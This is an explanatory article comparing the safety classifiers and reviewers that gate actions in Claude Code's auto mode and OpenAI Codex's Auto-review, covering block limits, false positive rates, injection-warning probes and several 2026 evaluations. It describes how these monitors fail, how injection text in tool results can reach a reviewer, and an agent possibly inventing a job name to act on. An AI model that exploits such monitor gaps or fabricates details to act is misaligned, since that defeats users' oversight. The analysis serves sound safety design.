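Claude Code returns to approval prompts after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. If errors were independent, only about one 200-action task in 80,000 would have three false blocks in a row. But Claude's second attempt will often resemble its first. If each new attempt had a 50% chance of being blocked for the same reason, a quarter of false blocks would turn into three in a row, and about 18% of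 200-action tasks would stop to wait for the user.

The user can also step in earlier. Claude Code shows a notification for most blocks and keeps a list of recent ones, from which the user can approve a retry. As of March, when Claude was running with no one to ask, Claude Code ended the whole run once it reached either limit. Now it skips the blocked action and continues, so a user might return to a job that is complete except for one step.

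Claude originally received the classifier's reason for a block, but in most sessions it now gets only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". This may also make recovery harder, because Claude has to guess which part of the command caused the problem, and a wrong guess uses up another of the three attempts.

### Warnings on incoming tool results

Auto mode also has an input trigger inside the agent. A separate probe scans web pages, files, command output and other tool results before Claude reads them. If the text looks like an attempt to take control of Claude, Claude still receives it, but the probe adds a warning to treat it with suspicion and keep to what the user asked for.

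The mild response suits a trigger that checks text before anyone knows how the agent will use it. If a detector as unreliable on tool results as ProtectAI v2 withheld everything it flagged, the agent could lose most of the information it needed.

A mistaken warning can still do some harm. If the probe flagged a project's setup guide, which is full of instructions, Claude might skip a necessary step. Anthropic hasn't published a false positive rate for the probe. The benefit is also hard to measure with current models. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, only 0.09% of injection attacks succeeded against Claude models without auto mode's safeguards, and none succeeded against the same models with them.

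Claude Code uses a warning in one other place, when Claude delegates work to a helper agent. The classifier checks the assignment, each of the helper's actions and finally the helper's whole record. It can block the assignment or any of the actions. If the final check finds a problem, Claude still gets the helper's results, with a warning at the top, so finished work isn't lost to a false alarm.

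### Why the command says more than the request

The instruction "Clean up old backups" could lead an agent to delete three expired copies from a folder the user named, or to erase a company's only copy of its customer database. An input trigger receives the same four words in both cases, so it has to allow both or block both. An action trigger checks which files the agent is about to delete, so it can stop the second deletion without interrupting the first.

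A check on actions also has less need to react to alarming vocabulary. A programmer may ask Claude to "kill the parent process" or study an old attack, and the check doesn't run until Claude proposes an action. Auto mode explicitly allows Claude to read, review and write security-related code as part of a task. But if the user says "don't push", the classifier can treat that as a reason to block a later push that its rules would otherwise allow.

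*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tests the opposite approach, in which a classifier chooses the agent's permissions based on the task, before the agent acts. Claude Haiku, used as the classifier, removed at least one necessary permission in 11% of tasks. RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model, did so in 21%. These rates are lower than a 55% chance of a false block in a 200-action task, but an agent can't finish the task without a necessary permission, whereas it can usually try something else after a false block.

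### What the command leaves out

Sometimes the text of a command doesn't show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", a common instruction to remove old build files and rebuild a program. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project, so it might remove only temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

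Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows a second model the effects. If that model objects, Caper restores the earlier state. In a test on 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a safe task that had the same request and command, Caper blocked 1.0% of the safe tasks. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous ones, compared with at least 35.3% for each of six existing systems. Giving the approving model a prediction of the effects instead reduced harm but not false blocks. Caper can't undo an email or a payment, so it runs commands without network access.

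Steps that each look reasonable can also add up to harm. An agent might delete last week's backup because a newer one exists, then overwrite the newer one an hour later while testing a script. Auto mode's classifier might notice this because it reads earlier tool calls, but it can't read their results. *Trajectory Risk-Aware Compression for Long-Horizon Agent Safety* (2026) found that misses in its tests came mostly from risks spread across steps like this. False positives came mostly from security-related words such as "disarm" and "webshell", so judging actions doesn't fully avoid the false alarms that vocabulary causes in input triggers.

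The user's unstated wishes are even harder to check. If a user says "cancel my job", Claude may look up the list of jobs and find the right one, but the classifier receives only a command to cancel a job that the user never named. It can't tell whether Claude found the name in the list or made it up. Blocking the command is a false positive if Claude chose the right job, but allowing it could destroy a colleague's work if Claude chose the wrong one. A more accurate classifier would still lack this information, so it may be best for Claude to ask the user which job they mean.

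Better wording can help a great deal when the problem is unclear rules rather than missing facts. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) added examples and counterexamples to the rules that models used to judge synthetic tool calls. One model's false positives fell from 30.6% to 4.8% of 252 harmless actions, and its recall rose from 89.3% to 98.2%. Beno works for a company that sells approval tools, but recall rose for all 23 models and false positives fell for 21.

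### Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex

In April 2026, OpenAI released a similar system for Codex called Auto-review. A separate reviewing agent checks only the actions that would take Codex outside its sandbox. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges that the default limits turn off network access, which also stops legitimate work such as downloading the software packages a project needs.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
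|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip review | Reads, edits in the working folder, actions the user's narrower rules allow | Anything the sandbox or the user's rules allow |
| What the reviewer reads | User messages, project instructions, tool calls | User messages, Codex's visible updates, tool calls and their results |
| After a block | Claude tries a safer route | Codex tries a safer route or asks the user |
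| Limit | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in one turn |
| At the limit | Approval prompts return | Codex stops the turn |

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer can also look up missing facts, although it rarely does. It could therefore confirm that a job belongs to the user, which auto mode's classifier can't do. But the reviewer reads tool results, so hostile text in them can reach it directly.

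Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that OpenAI employees had themselves approved. If the employees were always right, its false positive rate was 0.9% of reviewed actions. Because most actions never leave the sandbox, this is about 0.07% of all actions, or a 13% chance of at least one false block in 200 actions. This looks much better than auto mode's 55%, but the two companies may have counted different kinds of action. Some of the employees' approvals were probably careless, so some of the blocks counted as false were probably correct.

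OpenAI's sample of 10,000 actions included seven denials. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of them and stopped to ask the user after the other three. At that rate, a 200-action task has about a 6% chance of stopping for the user, whereas manual mode would interrupt it about 14 times. Seven denials are too few to estimate the recovery rate reliably. The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, which isn't comparable with Anthropic's 83% on 52 real cases.

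Both products let users override many false blocks, but not all. In Codex, the user can approve one retry of a denied action. The reviewer then checks the action again, taking that approval into account, and can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override the denial. In auto mode, the classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user with a good reason to take one of these actions must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

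If routine actions trigger too many reviews, OpenAI recommends changing the sandbox before changing the reviewer's instructions. For example, a user might add a scratch folder that Codex can write to, or allow one specific test command.
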